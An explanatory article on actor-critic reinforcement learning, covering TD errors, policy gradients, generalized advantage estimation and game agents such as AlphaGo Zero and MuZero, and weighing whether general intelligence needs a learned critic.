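# Actor-critic reinforcement learning and whether general intelligence requires it

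## What is claimed, and what it is claimed against

Actor-critic reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a computer system learns from reward using two parts. The actor chooses actions. The critic estimates how well things are likely to go from the current situation, and the system uses changes in that estimate to correct the actor's choices. Some researchers hold that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the intellectual range of a person, will need such a system. Others hold that a language model can reach AGI without a critic, either by learning only to predict human text or by adding a simpler kind of reward training.

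### The parts of a learning agent

A bicycle courier who has just moved to a new city is an example of an agent, something that perceives and acts. At each junction she knows where she is, what time it is and which parcels are left, and she picks a turn. Her policy is the rule that gives the probability of each turn in each situation; in software the policy is usually a neural network. The fee for each delivery is her reward. The return is her total pay from a given moment to the end of the shift, often with later pay counted for less. *Reinforcement-Learning Model*, a chapter from a survey of the field, describes the same loop in general terms, with an agent that observes the state of its environment, acts, receives a single number, and should come to favour actions that raise the long-run sum of those numbers.

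The courier is paid only after dozens of turns, and a good turn may be followed by a puncture an hour later. With experience, though, she learns to estimate how much she will earn in the rest of her shift from any given corner. This estimate is a value function. Suppose it is £40 when she turns onto a bridge and rises to £46 when she finds the bridge clear. She hasn't been paid yet, but the £6 increase makes her more likely to repeat the turn. In an actor-critic system, the actor holds the policy and makes the turn, while the critic learns the value function and provides the £6 increase as feedback.

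The computer scientist Richard Sutton described chess in the same way in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Richard Sutton*, 2025). Taking an opponent's piece raises the player's prediction of winning, and the rise reinforces the move at once, before the game ends. He thought the same principle applied to a founder who waits ten years for a startup to pay off. Sutton's full agent also has a perception component, which identifies the agent's situation, and a world model, which predicts what will follow from an action. Sutton (2022) had argued that several disciplines have converged on this set of parts under different names.

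A language model first learns from other people's experience. Suppose a company builds a software courier and, before its first shift, trains it on an enormous archive of messages and route logs that human couriers wrote. It learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. The base model will ride much as the couriers in the archive did, with the same bad habits, although fees have never influenced its choices. Pretraining on human text is thus a form of imitation learning, learning to reproduce behaviour shown in data. Post-training is everything the company does to the model afterwards. The company may train it to copy a hand-picked set of excellent shifts, and may then send it out to ride and reward it by results.

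### What would count as general intelligence

AGI has no agreed definition, and according to *Pathways to AGI* (2026) some people think it has already arrived. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has suggested that current commercial models may have reached a kind of AGI, pointing out that Anthropic's model Claude writes code about as well as the company's best engineers.

Her test concerns work that people already do, as do many published definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists several. OpenAI's charter refers to economically valuable tasks but doesn't specify which tasks count or what share of them is enough. Researchers who survey experts often ask about machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Another approach, based on psychometrics, is to divide intelligence into ten domains, such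 as memory and reasoning, and adapt human test batteries to AI. A system could pass any of these tests with an ability it acquired entirely before release, because the score doesn't depend on how it acquired the ability.

The standard for general intelligence is hard to define. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that "human-level" has no definite reference point, since people differ in schooling, culture and access to tools, and there is no standard list of tasks. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human abilities are too narrow to be called "general".

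Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI at the Astera Institute, has a more demanding standard for AGI. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he says existing systems are not AGI because none of them could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue with no human help. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), he sets a still higher standard by imagining a population of genius-level minds sealed in a data centre for the equivalent of a hundred years, with a virtual world to live in and no new information from outside. He expects that real geniuses would develop whole new sciences and schools of philosophy, and that language models would not.

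The same machine can count as AGI under one of these two kinds of definition and not under the other. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), the host asked Byrnes whether AGI was a few years away, and he replied that it depended on the definition. The host then proposed defining it as AI that could take over eighty percent of salaried jobs. Byrnes bet against it, but said he was not very confident and had not thought about it much. His firm prediction is about open-ended discovery. Someone who defines AGI only by existing jobs could accept all of his argument about discovery and still expect language models to reach AGI.

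A reasonable working definition is that AGI is AI that can do, and learn to do, the range of intellectual work people can. Morris and colleagues, whose scheme of AGI levels appears in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), also expect a general system to be able to learn new skills. But this leaves open how lasting the learning must be. Language models already show in-context learning, in which the input changes a model's behaviour while its weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, stay fixed. Continual learning is stronger, because the system makes lasting gains in knowledge and skill while it is in use. Most current systems lack it, as *What are the real problems of continual learning?* explains, so a model that is given an explanation in one conversation normally retains nothing of it in the next.

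Some definitions of intelligence favour one side of the dispute before any evidence is considered. Sutton told Patel that having a goal is the essence of intelligence, and that predicting the next token is not a goal because the prediction doesn't influence what comes next. Under that definition, a purely pretrained model isn't intelligent, whatever it can do. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) quotes Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's well-known definition of intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This also refers to goals, but it measures how well an agent achieves them, so a model that learned everything from text could in principle score well.

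### Four claims inside one

"AGI needs actor-critic learning" can mean any of the following:

- General intelligence needs learning from reward.
- General intelligence needs a learned value function.
- The value function must be a component separate from the policy.
- Both parts must go on learning while the system is in use.

Someone can accept that general intelligence needs reward without accepting that it needs a critic. The courier could ignore her running estimate, ride ten whole shifts, compare the earnings and keep the habits from the shifts that earned the most. This is critic-free reinforcement learning, and several methods for training language models work in roughly this way.

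Someone could also think a value function is indispensable but deny that it must be a separate part. A single network might produce both the turn and the estimate. Or the courier might keep only estimates and always take the turn with the highest one, in which case she has a value function but no distinct actor.

Unlike the others, learning in use has no necessary connection with critics. A system could keep updating its weights without any reward, by predicting what it will see next and correcting its errors. Sutton says that his world model learns from observed consequences in roughly this way. And an actor-critic system can stop learning when its makers release it. So if frozen language models fall short because they cannot learn after release, that is a reason to want continual learning, but it would take a further argument to show that continual learning requires a critic.

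### Three ways to disagree

The boldest opposing view is that pretraining alone is enough for general intelligence. On this view, human text records so much reasoning that a model that predicted the text well enough could do the reasoning too. If that is right, general intelligence does not require the machine itself to learn from reward.

A more moderate view is that pretraining plus critic-free reward training is enough for general intelligence. Its defenders agree that a model should practise and be rewarded for success, but they deny that this requires training a value function.

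Others suggest that a language model learns its own critic, so nobody needs to build one. A network that has learned to predict long stretches of human problem-solving might also learn to represent whether an attempt is going well. If researchers found such an estimate inside a model and showed that the model relied on it, that would weaken the case for a separate critic but strengthen the actor-critic side's case that general intelligence involves some sort of value function.

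The best-known participants do not divide clearly into two sides. Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), expects AGI to be a kind of "actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning" that nobody has invented yet, with the human brain as the nearest example. Sutton wants agents that learn from their own experience throughout their lives, and in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026) he puts fluent use of language at "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, denies that scaling language models will reach human-level AI and is pursuing world models joined to a system that acts and learns from the consequences, according to the AI news site Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026). Patel replied to Sutton in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025) that imitating human text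 gives reward training a useful starting point, though he agrees that "true AGI" must learn continuously from its environment.

### Three senses of "needed"

Saying that general intelligence needs actor-critic reinforcement learning can mean that, in principle, no system without it could be an AGI, whatever its size. One counterexample would refute this claim, but no number of disappointing systems could prove it. The human brain cannot prove it either. Byrnes calls the brain an existence proof, and it does show that some learning algorithm can produce general intelligence. If neuroscientists established that the brain's algorithm is an actor-critic one, they would have shown that such a design can be enough, but not that it is necessary.

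Byrnes accepts that imitation could work in principle. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he imagines an imitation learner watching a deep Q network, a program that learns the value of each possible action, as it improves at the Atari game Breakout over a million steps. With unlimited computing power, an ideal imitator would eventually identify the program behind the moves and run the same learning process itself. It would then contain a value function although its own training used no reward, so whether a system contains a value function is a separate question from whether it was trained on reward. But Byrnes objects that real imitators are transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and that a transformer with frozen weights has no practical way to reproduce a million steps of another system's learning.

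This is a claim about what is needed at an affordable cost. Sutton makes the same kind of claim about human data. He told Patel that there is never any reason why starting from human knowledge "has to be bad", but that in practice it has always turned out badly because researchers become attached to the knowledge and neglect methods that scale. The useful evidence comes from training similar systems on the same task and computing budget, with and without a critic, and seeing how the gap in performance changes as tasks get longer. A result from ten-minute problems may not carry over to a year-long project, where reward comes far less often. The answer can also change when computing gets cheaper.

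In the weakest sense, the claim is that actor-critic learning is the most likely route to general intelligence. This is a forecast, and whether it comes true depends on money and research effort as well as algorithms. Transformer reports that David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, raised over $1 billion in April 2026 for a company that aims to build superintelligence without imitating human data. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, thinks there is a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. Patel thinks that language models could reach AGI first and then build successors that follow Sutton's plan. In that case, later AGIs would use Sutton's design even though the first didn't need it, so a forecast about which design eventually wins is little evidence of which is necessary.

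The leading language models of 2026 are an awkward test of these claims because companies trained them by reward after pretraining, so their performance cannot show what pretraining alone would have achieved. Companies at first mostly rewarded answers that people liked, but increasingly reward answers that a program can check. They then freeze the weights. People disagree about how much each stage contributes. Transformer attributes much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding to reward training on checkable tasks, while Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that post-training mostly selects among behaviours that pretraining had already supplied. Even when a company is known to have used reward, it may not have used a critic.

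## How an actor and a critic learn together

An actor-critic system improves in small steps, and at each step one number corrects both parts. For the courier on the bridge, that number was the £6 rise in her estimate. It is called the temporal-difference (TD) error: the reward received plus the value of the new situation, minus the value of the old one. In symbols it is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

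where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $r_t$ is the reward that follows the action $a_t$, and $V$ is the critic's value function. The discount $\gamma$ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later reward counts. With $\gamma = 1$, the courier's error is $0 + 46 - 40 = 6$.

A learning step goes like this:

1. The actor draws an action at random, using the probabilities in its policy.
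2. The environment returns a reward and a new situation.
3. The system computes the TD error from the reward and the critic's estimates for the old and new situations.
4. It moves the critic's estimate for the old situation a fraction of the way towards $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$. With a fraction of 0.1, the courier's £40 becomes £40.60.
5. It adjusts the actor so that the action just taken becomes more likely after a positive error and less likely after a negative one.

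The £46 is a guess too, because the shift still has hours left. Using a later estimate in place of an outcome not yet observed is called bootstrapping. It works because later estimates tend to be better informed, and because real fees eventually correct them. Corrections also spread backwards. Once the estimate for the approach to the bridge has risen, the junction before it will produce a positive error the next time the courier rides through. After enough shifts, a turn early in the morning can get credit for a delivery in the afternoon.

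### Learning from outcomes alone

The adjustment to the actor follows a formula called the policy gradient. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to a network's weights raises some quantity fastest, and here the quantity is the expected return. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, write it as

$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \Psi_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

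The policy $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, given the weights $\theta$. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction of change in the weights that makes the chosen action more likely. $\Psi_t$ is the credit for that action, and it sets how far the weights move in that direction, or in the opposite direction if the credit is negative. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many attempts.

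Several quantities can serve as the credit. The simplest is the total reward of the attempt. Others are the reward that came after the action, that reward minus a reference level, and the TD error. If the value function is exact, all of them give the same gradient on average, but some vary much more than others from one attempt to the next.

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave the best-known method that needs no value function. He called it REINFORCE. After each attempt, it changes every weight $w$ by

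$$\Delta w = \alpha \,(r - b)\, e$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size, $r$ is the reward, $b$ is a reference level called the baseline, and $e$ is the derivative of the log-probability of what the network did with respect to $w$. Williams proved that, with a constant step size, the average change is exactly $\alpha$ times the gradient of expected reward. The method never has to calculate that gradient or model the environment.

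For a task with many steps and one reward at the end, Williams added up the derivatives over the whole attempt and multiplied the sum by that reward, so every action gets equal credit. If the courier has an unusually good day, REINFORCE makes all of that day's turns more likely, including a wrong turn that delayed her by ten minutes. This error averages out because the wrong turn occurs more often on bad days than on good ones, but that takes many shifts. Williams found the method "generally very slow even when it succeeds", and slower still when reward came only at the end.

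The baseline makes this cheaper. The courier might subtract her usual daily pay, so that an ordinary day changes nothing and only the surprise counts. Lecture slides from McGill University include a short proof that this leaves the average gradient alone. The probabilities of all the actions in a situation add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so the changes in those probabilities add up to 0, and multiplying every change by the same number $b(s)$ still gives 0:

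$$\sum_a b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The baseline can be any number that does not depend on the action. Williams's theorem gave no reason to prefer one baseline to another, but his experiments convinced him that a baseline that tracks recent reward greatly speeds up learning.

A natural baseline is the value of the current situation. Subtracting it from the value of an action gives the advantage, which measures how much better the action is than the policy's average in that situation:

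$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and following the policy afterwards. According to Schulman and colleagues, using the advantage as the credit gives almost the lowest possible variance. The true advantage is unknown, so the system has to estimate it, and most of the choices in designing a critic are about how to do that.

### A choice between left and right

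Suppose an agent starts each attempt by choosing left or right with equal probability. Left leads to a state from which it succeeds 80% of the time, and right leads to one from which it succeeds 20% of the time. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The value of the starting state is therefore 0.5, and the true advantage of going left is $0.8 - 0.5 = +0.3$.

A correct critic gives going left a credit of +0.3 on every attempt, before the attempt ends. Without the critic's estimate for the left state, the agent has to wait for the outcome and subtract 0.5, so the credit is +0.5 after a success and −0.5 after a failure. The mean is still $0.8 \times 0.5 - 0.2 \times 0.5 = +0.3$, but the variance is now 0.16, and the better choice gets negative credit on one attempt in five. Averaging many attempts reduces this variation. The standard deviation of the credit falls from 0.4 for one attempt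 to 0.04 for the average of a hundred.

We can calculate the effect on the actor if the policy has a single weight $\theta$ and goes left with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At $\theta = 0$, where both directions are equally likely, the true gradient is 0.15. If the raw outcome serves as credit, the updates average 0.15 but have a variance of 0.1025. Subtracting a baseline of 0.5 reduces the variance to 0.04. With credit from the correct critic, every update is exactly 0.15, whichever way the agent went.

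The critic needs enough attempts to learn that the left state is worth 0.8. Reusing that estimate then reduces the number of attempts needed for later updates. Konda and Tsitsiklis, in *Actor-Critic Algorithms*, criticize actor-only methods for estimating each new gradient independently of earlier ones and so never accumulating what they have learned. A critic carries over information from earlier attempts, which remains useful as long as the policy changes slowly.

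Now suppose the critic wrongly rates the left state at 0.4, while its estimate for the start is still 0.5. The credit for going left is then $0.4 - 0.5 = -0.1$, which has the wrong sign, and more attempts won't correct it as long as the critic stays wrong. Statisticians call this kind of persistent error bias. Schulman and colleagues consider it more harmful than variance, because a biased method can settle on a solution that is not even locally optimal, even with unlimited samples.

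An agent can still learn the correct choice when one action gets the wrong credit. If the critic correctly rates the right state at 0.2, going right gets a credit of −0.3. Making right less likely makes left more likely, so the average update still favours left, but it is 0.05 instead of 0.15, and the agent learns a third as fast. If the critic rated the left state at 0.1, below the right state, the average update would be −0.025 and the agent would learn to go right. So the critic's values can be badly wrong as long as they rank the options correctly.

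A critic that keeps learning from outcomes should eventually raise its estimate to 0.8. It may not if its network cannot distinguish the left state from a worse state, or if the policy changes faster than the critic can adjust.

### Adjusting how far to trust the critic

A designer does not have to choose between the critic's estimate and the final outcome. Generalized advantage estimation, the method that Schulman and colleagues proposed, mixes them:

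$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

$\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage of the action at step $t$, and each $\delta$ is the TD error of one step. The parameter $\lambda$ (lambda), from 0 to 1, sets how much weight later errors get. At $\lambda = 0$ only the immediate error remains, so the critic's next estimate stands in for all later rewards. At $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate estimates cancel, because each is added once and subtracted once, leaving the observed return minus the critic's estimate for the state at step $t$.

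In the left/right example there are two errors to add. The first is the critic's estimate for the left state minus 0.5. The second is the final outcome minus the critic's estimate for the left state. With $\gamma = 1$, the credit for going left has these properties:

| $\lambda$ | Mean credit, critic correct (0.8) | Mean credit, critic wrong (0.4) | Variance with either critic |
|---|---|---|---|
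| 0 | +0.3 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +0.3 | +0.1 | 0.04 |
| 1 | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0.16 |

With the wrong critic, the mean credit is $-0.1 + 0.4\lambda$, so any $\lambda$ above 0.25 restores the correct sign, but raising $\lambda$ also increases the variance. Raising $\lambda$ doesn't help when the critic is correct, but in practice a designer does not know how good the critic is.

The discount $\gamma$ also reduces variance by shrinking the contribution of distant rewards, but it causes bias even when the critic is perfect. Roughly, the agent ignores rewards that arrive much more than $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps later. At $\gamma = 0.99$ that is a hundred steps, which is too short for a task whose only reward comes after ten thousand. Schulman and colleagues found that the best $\lambda$ was much lower than the best $\gamma$, probably because a reasonably accurate critic introduces little bias.

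Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, worked out how this trade-off depends on the number of attempts the system averages before each update. They compared each method's estimated gradient with the true one, using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the two directions coincide. Their approximation is

$$\text{expected cosine} \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

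where $B$ is the number of attempts per update. The noise scale $\nu$ measures the variance, and $c$ is the cosine that would remain if the noise were averaged away entirely. Increasing $B$ shrinks the noise term, but it cannot raise the result above $c$, and bootstrapping from an inaccurate critic lowers $c$.

They tested the formula on two simulated control tasks, swinging up a pendulum and making a two-legged figure run, where they could run about two million attempts to establish the true gradient. They measured $c$ and $\nu$ at one large batch size and used them to predict the cosine at six smaller ones. The median error was 0.003 for the runner and 0.015 for the pendulum. For the runner, every estimator that bootstrapped from a critic had a lower $c$ than the critic-free estimator. The critic-based estimators had less noise in 66 of 90 comparisons. Those that relied most on the critic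 lost more accuracy as training went on. A critic therefore helps most when attempts are scarce, and the benefit can disappear with enough attempts.

### What a critic is for

The claim that a system "uses a critic" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them is weak evidence for the others.

The critic's most modest use is as a baseline, where the system waits for the actual return and subtracts the critic's estimate for the situation in which it acted. This is the $\lambda = 1$ row of the table. A bad critic can make the actor's updates noisier but cannot bias them. In the control experiments of Wei and colleagues, a version that used the critic only as a baseline had scores within 0.004 of one that bootstrapped lightly, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who built such a system could reasonably doubt that the critic was central to it.

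The critic can also assign credit within an attempt by bootstrapping. If the courier makes a brilliant turn and has a puncture an hour later, a baseline alone gives the turn less credit because the puncture lowered the day's pay. With bootstrapping, if her estimate of the day's pay rises by £6 after the turn and falls by £15 after the puncture, the turn is credited with the gain and the puncture with the loss. Bootstrapping accounts for most of the reduction in variance and all of the bias.

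Bootstrapping also lets a system learn before the attempt ends. Sutton argued in 1988 that a learner that corrects each prediction using the next one needs less memory and less computation at any moment than a learner that waits for the outcome. He also claimed that it makes better use of its experience and predicts more accurately. Waiting does little harm when a task takes a few minutes. But if a startup takes ten years to pay off, a founder who could learn only from final outcomes would get perhaps four lessons in a career.

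Finally, an agent can use the critic while deciding what to do. With a world model, the courier can imagine each of three turns and compare the values of the places they lead to, without imagining the rest of the shift. Game-playing programs rely heavily on this kind of search, which requires the critic to stay in the finished system. In the other uses, the critic affects behaviour only by changing the actor during training, so the developer can delete it afterwards. The claim that general intelligence needs a critic for planning is therefore much stronger than the claim that a critic makes training more efficient.

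### From a balancing pole to convergence proofs

The idea of learning from successive estimates is older than the actor-critic design. Sutton traced it to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which compared its evaluations of successive positions and used the difference to correct the earlier evaluation.

Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983) combined this kind of learning with a separate actor. The system had to balance a pole hinged to a movable cart by pushing the cart. The only feedback was a failure signal when the pole fell past a critical angle or the cart reached the end of its track. A fall might result from a push made many steps earlier, and the signal did not identify which one. An earlier program, BOXES, recorded the average time until failure after each action and chose the action with the longest average. After 600 trials, it could keep the pole up for 72,000 time steps.

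The 1983 system had two simple neuron-like units. The actor, called the associative search element, chose the pushes. The critic, called the adaptive critic element, learned to predict failure from the positions and speeds of the cart and pole. If a push brought a leaning pole back towards upright, the critic predicted failure less strongly, and this change rewarded the push at once, even though the external signal had not changed. Together, the two units learned to balance the pole.

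A homework sheet from National Taiwan University restates the equations. The critic's prediction $p$ is a weighted sum of its inputs, and its internal signal is

$$\hat{r}(t) = r(t) + \gamma p(t) - p(t-1)$$

which is the modern TD error with the time index shifted by one. The system also keeps a fading record, now called an eligibility trace, of which inputs and actions were recently active. When an error arrives, it adjusts each weight in proportion to its trace, so a push from a few steps ago gets some of the credit too. $\lambda$ plays a similar part in generalized advantage estimation.

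Barto and colleagues argued that each unit in a larger adaptive network would face a learning problem at least as hard as balancing the pole, which they did not intend mainly as an engineering problem. Williams later described the design as a learner that can handle only immediate reward, joined to a predictor that turns delayed reward into immediate reward, which is still what a critic does.

The design had worked on one problem, balancing a pole, but until the end of the 1990s researchers had proved little about it for policies more complicated than a table. Konda and Tsitsiklis then gave one of the first such proofs, and Sutton and three co-authors independently presented similar ideas at the same time. Sutton's group showed that experience, together with an approximation of each action's value or advantage, is enough to estimate the policy gradient.

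Konda and Tsitsiklis noticed that the critic does not need to learn the complete value function, which could contain billions of numbers for a large problem. The actor can move in only as many directions as it has weights, and differences in value that no change of those weights could exploit do not affect the gradient. The critic therefore needs only a projection of the value function onto the directions open to the actor. They concluded that designers should choose the critic's inputs to suit the actor.

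Their proof also requires the actor to learn more slowly than the critic, with a step size that becomes negligible relative to the critic's as training continues. The policy then changes slowly enough for the critic to evaluate it. Under these and some other conditions, the gradient gets arbitrarily close to zero, which usually means that the policy approaches a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve. A very different policy might still be much better. The proof also assumes that the critic is a weighted sum of features, which are recalculated as the actor's weights change. Most critics are now deep networks, so the guarantee does not extend to them.

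### Neither part is strictly necessary

REINFORCE learns with an actor and no critic. Williams proved that its updates follow the gradient of expected reward on average, even though it never estimates the value of any situation, so learning from reward does not logically require a value function. He could not prove that the method always converges, however, and he noted that one simple version has a small chance of settling permanently on the worse of two actions.

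Q-learning does without a separate actor. It learns the value of each action directly, using the update

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left[r_t + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s_{t+1},a) - Q(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The expression in brackets is a TD error that assumes the agent will take the best-looking action next. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that value-based methods like this have no explicit policy and typically choose the action with the highest estimate. Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) pointed to Q-learning's proven abilities in Markov decision problems where the agent does not know in advance how its actions change the situation. In a Markov decision problem, the current situation contains everything relevant to what happens next. If the situations and actions are few enough to list in a table, the agent keeps trying all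 of them, and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, Q-learning converges to the best policy.

These results refute only the strongest version of the actor-critic claim. Q-learning depends completely on a value function, so it doesn't support the view that general intelligence can do without one. REINFORCE does support that view, but its theorem doesn't limit how many attempts a hard problem will take. The remaining argument for having both an actor and a critic is that together they may learn from fewer samples, in less time and more stably.

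The number of samples matters more as tasks get longer. Wei and colleagues showed that, for a critic-free method with a single bounded reward at the end, the variance grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. When they lengthened attempts from 5 steps to 200, they measured a rise in the noise scale from 13 to 533 for the pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 for the runner. With 5-step attempts on the pendulum, 4 attempts per update were enough for the critic-free method to beat one that relied heavily on its critic. It needed 256 at 25 steps and 65,536 at 200. These are small simulated problems, and a steady increase over 200 steps is weak evidence about what would happen over a million. But the results make it plausible that a method that is merely inefficient on short tasks could be impractical on long ones.

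Extra computers can run a thousand ten-minute attempts at once, but they cannot make a year-long attempt finish sooner. A critic can give the actor feedback during that year if it has learned something useful about the intermediate stages from other sources.

A critic can make learning less stable, but bootstrapping is safe when the agent keeps a separate estimate for every situation. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard proof for a fixed policy. Each new estimate is the expected reward plus $\gamma$ times a weighted average of the old estimates for what comes next. An average cannot be further off than its worst member, so a full round of updates multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a largest error of 10 falls to at most 9, then to at most 8.1, and so on towards zero.

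Large problems have too many situations for a table, so the critic has to use function approximation, in which one set of weights produces all the estimates. Correcting one estimate then changes others. Suppose a critic has a single weight $w$ and estimates the value of one corner as $w$ and the next as $2w$. Neither corner ever leads to any pay, so the correct value of $w$ is 0. Suppose also that $w$ starts at 1, $\gamma = 0.9$ and the step size is 0.1. The ride from the first corner to the second produces an error of $0.9 \times 2 - 1 = 0.8$, and the update raises $w$ to 1.08. This raises the second corner's estimate by twice as much as the first's, so the next error is larger. After a hundred repetitions of this ride, $w$ is about 2,200.

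If the critic also trains on what happens after the second corner, where the shift ends without pay, the estimates no longer diverge. That step produces an error of $-2w$ and lowers $w$ by $0.4w$, which outweighs the rise of $0.08w$. Divergence in this example requires bootstrapping, shared weights and training on a different mix of situations from the one the policy meets. Q-learning can diverge this way because it can learn from experience that another policy collected, and so can an actor-critic system that trains on old data. REINFORCE cannot, because it never uses one estimate to correct another.

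Konda and Tsitsiklis wrote that methods with only a critic are guaranteed to converge only "in very limited settings", and gave this as a reason to add an actor that follows a gradient. Among their own actor-critic methods, the critic that relied least on bootstrapping had the strongest guarantee. They still expected the critics that relied on it more to perform better in practice, because those critics' estimates would vary much less.

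## What game and control agents show about each part

In theory an agent can learn without an actor or without a critic. Most of the evidence on how much it loses in practice comes from games and simulated robots, where researchers have built strong systems with one part merged, replaced or missing.

### One network or two

AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used one neural network to give the probability of each move and another to predict the winner. For AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind merged them into a single network with two outputs. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero started from random play and used no human games.

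The move probabilities serve as the actor. The predicted winner serves as the critic's value, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The program combines them in a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising sequences of moves before each real move. At every position in the search, it follows the move with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + U(s,a), \qquad U(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}$$

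$P$ is the actor's probability for the move, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $Q$ is the average of the critic's values for the positions it led to. The search therefore starts with the moves the actor gives the highest probability, and the critic's values have more influence as visits accumulate.

Suppose the actor gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B 0.12, and take the constant of proportionality as 1. The search tries A first. If the critic rates the resulting positions at −0.1, A's score after two visits is $-0.1 + 0.2 = 0.1$. That is below B's 0.12, so the search tries B next. If the critic rates the position after B at +0.3, B's score rises to 0.36 and the next visits go to B.

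AlphaGo Zero chooses its real move according to the visit counts. Training then shifts the actor's probabilities towards those counts and the critic's prediction towards the actual winner. The actor learns by imitating a search that the critic helped to guide, and the critic learns from finished games without bootstrapping. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, the program won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee.

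To test whether merging the networks had helped, Silver and colleagues trained four versions on a fixed set of AlphaGo Zero's games. Two versions used separate networks to predict moves and winners, and two used a combined network. Each pair included an older and a newer architecture. All four versions played with the same search and five seconds per move. Combining the networks added about 600 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The combined network predicted moves slightly less accurately but predicted winners better. Some of the gain came from faster computation, but Silver and colleagues considered the shared representation more important, since it had to be useful for both predictions.

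This is good evidence that the value function need not be a separate component, but it is no evidence that an agent can do without one, because all four versions estimated values and learned from games that a critic had helped to produce.

### Playing with half the network

A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, reached an Elo rating of 5,185. When it skipped the search and played the actor's most probable move, its rating was 3,055, a little below the first AlphaGo's.

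Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, also tested the critic on its own in two related chess programs, DeepMind's AlphaZero and the open-source Leela Chess Zero. The critic-only player rated the position after each legal move and chose the move with the highest rating.

| Program | Measure | Actor only | Critic only | Both, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
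| AlphaZero | Elo | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| AlphaZero | Puzzles solved | 56.1% | 82.0% | 95.6% |
| Leela | Elo | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Leela | Puzzles solved | 88.6% | 95.9% | 99.6% |

The critic beat the actor in both programs, but it also used more computation. AlphaZero's actor needed 4.5 milliseconds per position and its critic needed 127, because the critic had to consider every legal move separately. AlphaZero's actor had also learned from searches that used the critic. The table therefore shows that a critic is useful during play, but not how well an actor would have played without ever learning from one.

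### A critic inside a learned world

AlphaGo Zero's search needs the rules of Go to work out what position follows each move. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) removed this requirement with MuZero, in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. MuZero converts its observations into a hidden state, a list of numbers, and learns how each action changes that state. It predicts the policy, the value and the next reward from the hidden state.

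The hidden state only has to support those predictions, not resemble the board, so the critic helps determine what the world model learns. This matters most in board games, because MuZero trains its model over five imagined steps at a time, and five moves from the middle of a Go game contain no reward. The policy and value are then the only informative targets. In Atari games, where episodes can be long, the critic also bootstraps, learning from several observed rewards plus the search's estimate of what follows.

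MuZero equalled AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules. It also set a record on a standard set of 57 Atari games. Planning mattered less in Atari than in Go, and MuZero still played well when it followed its actor with almost no search.

In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (*Nature*, 2025), Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues present DreamerV3. Its world model learns to reconstruct what the agent sees and predict what comes next. The actor practises in imagined sequences of 16 steps, and the critic estimates the reward that would follow. With the discount set at 0.997, the steps beyond the sixteenth would carry $0.997^{16}$, or about 95%, of the total weight in a task that continues indefinitely. Nearly all of the return that the actor is trying to increase is therefore the critic's estimate. When it acts in the real environment, DreamerV3 samples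 from the actor without looking ahead, so a developer could delete the critic after training.

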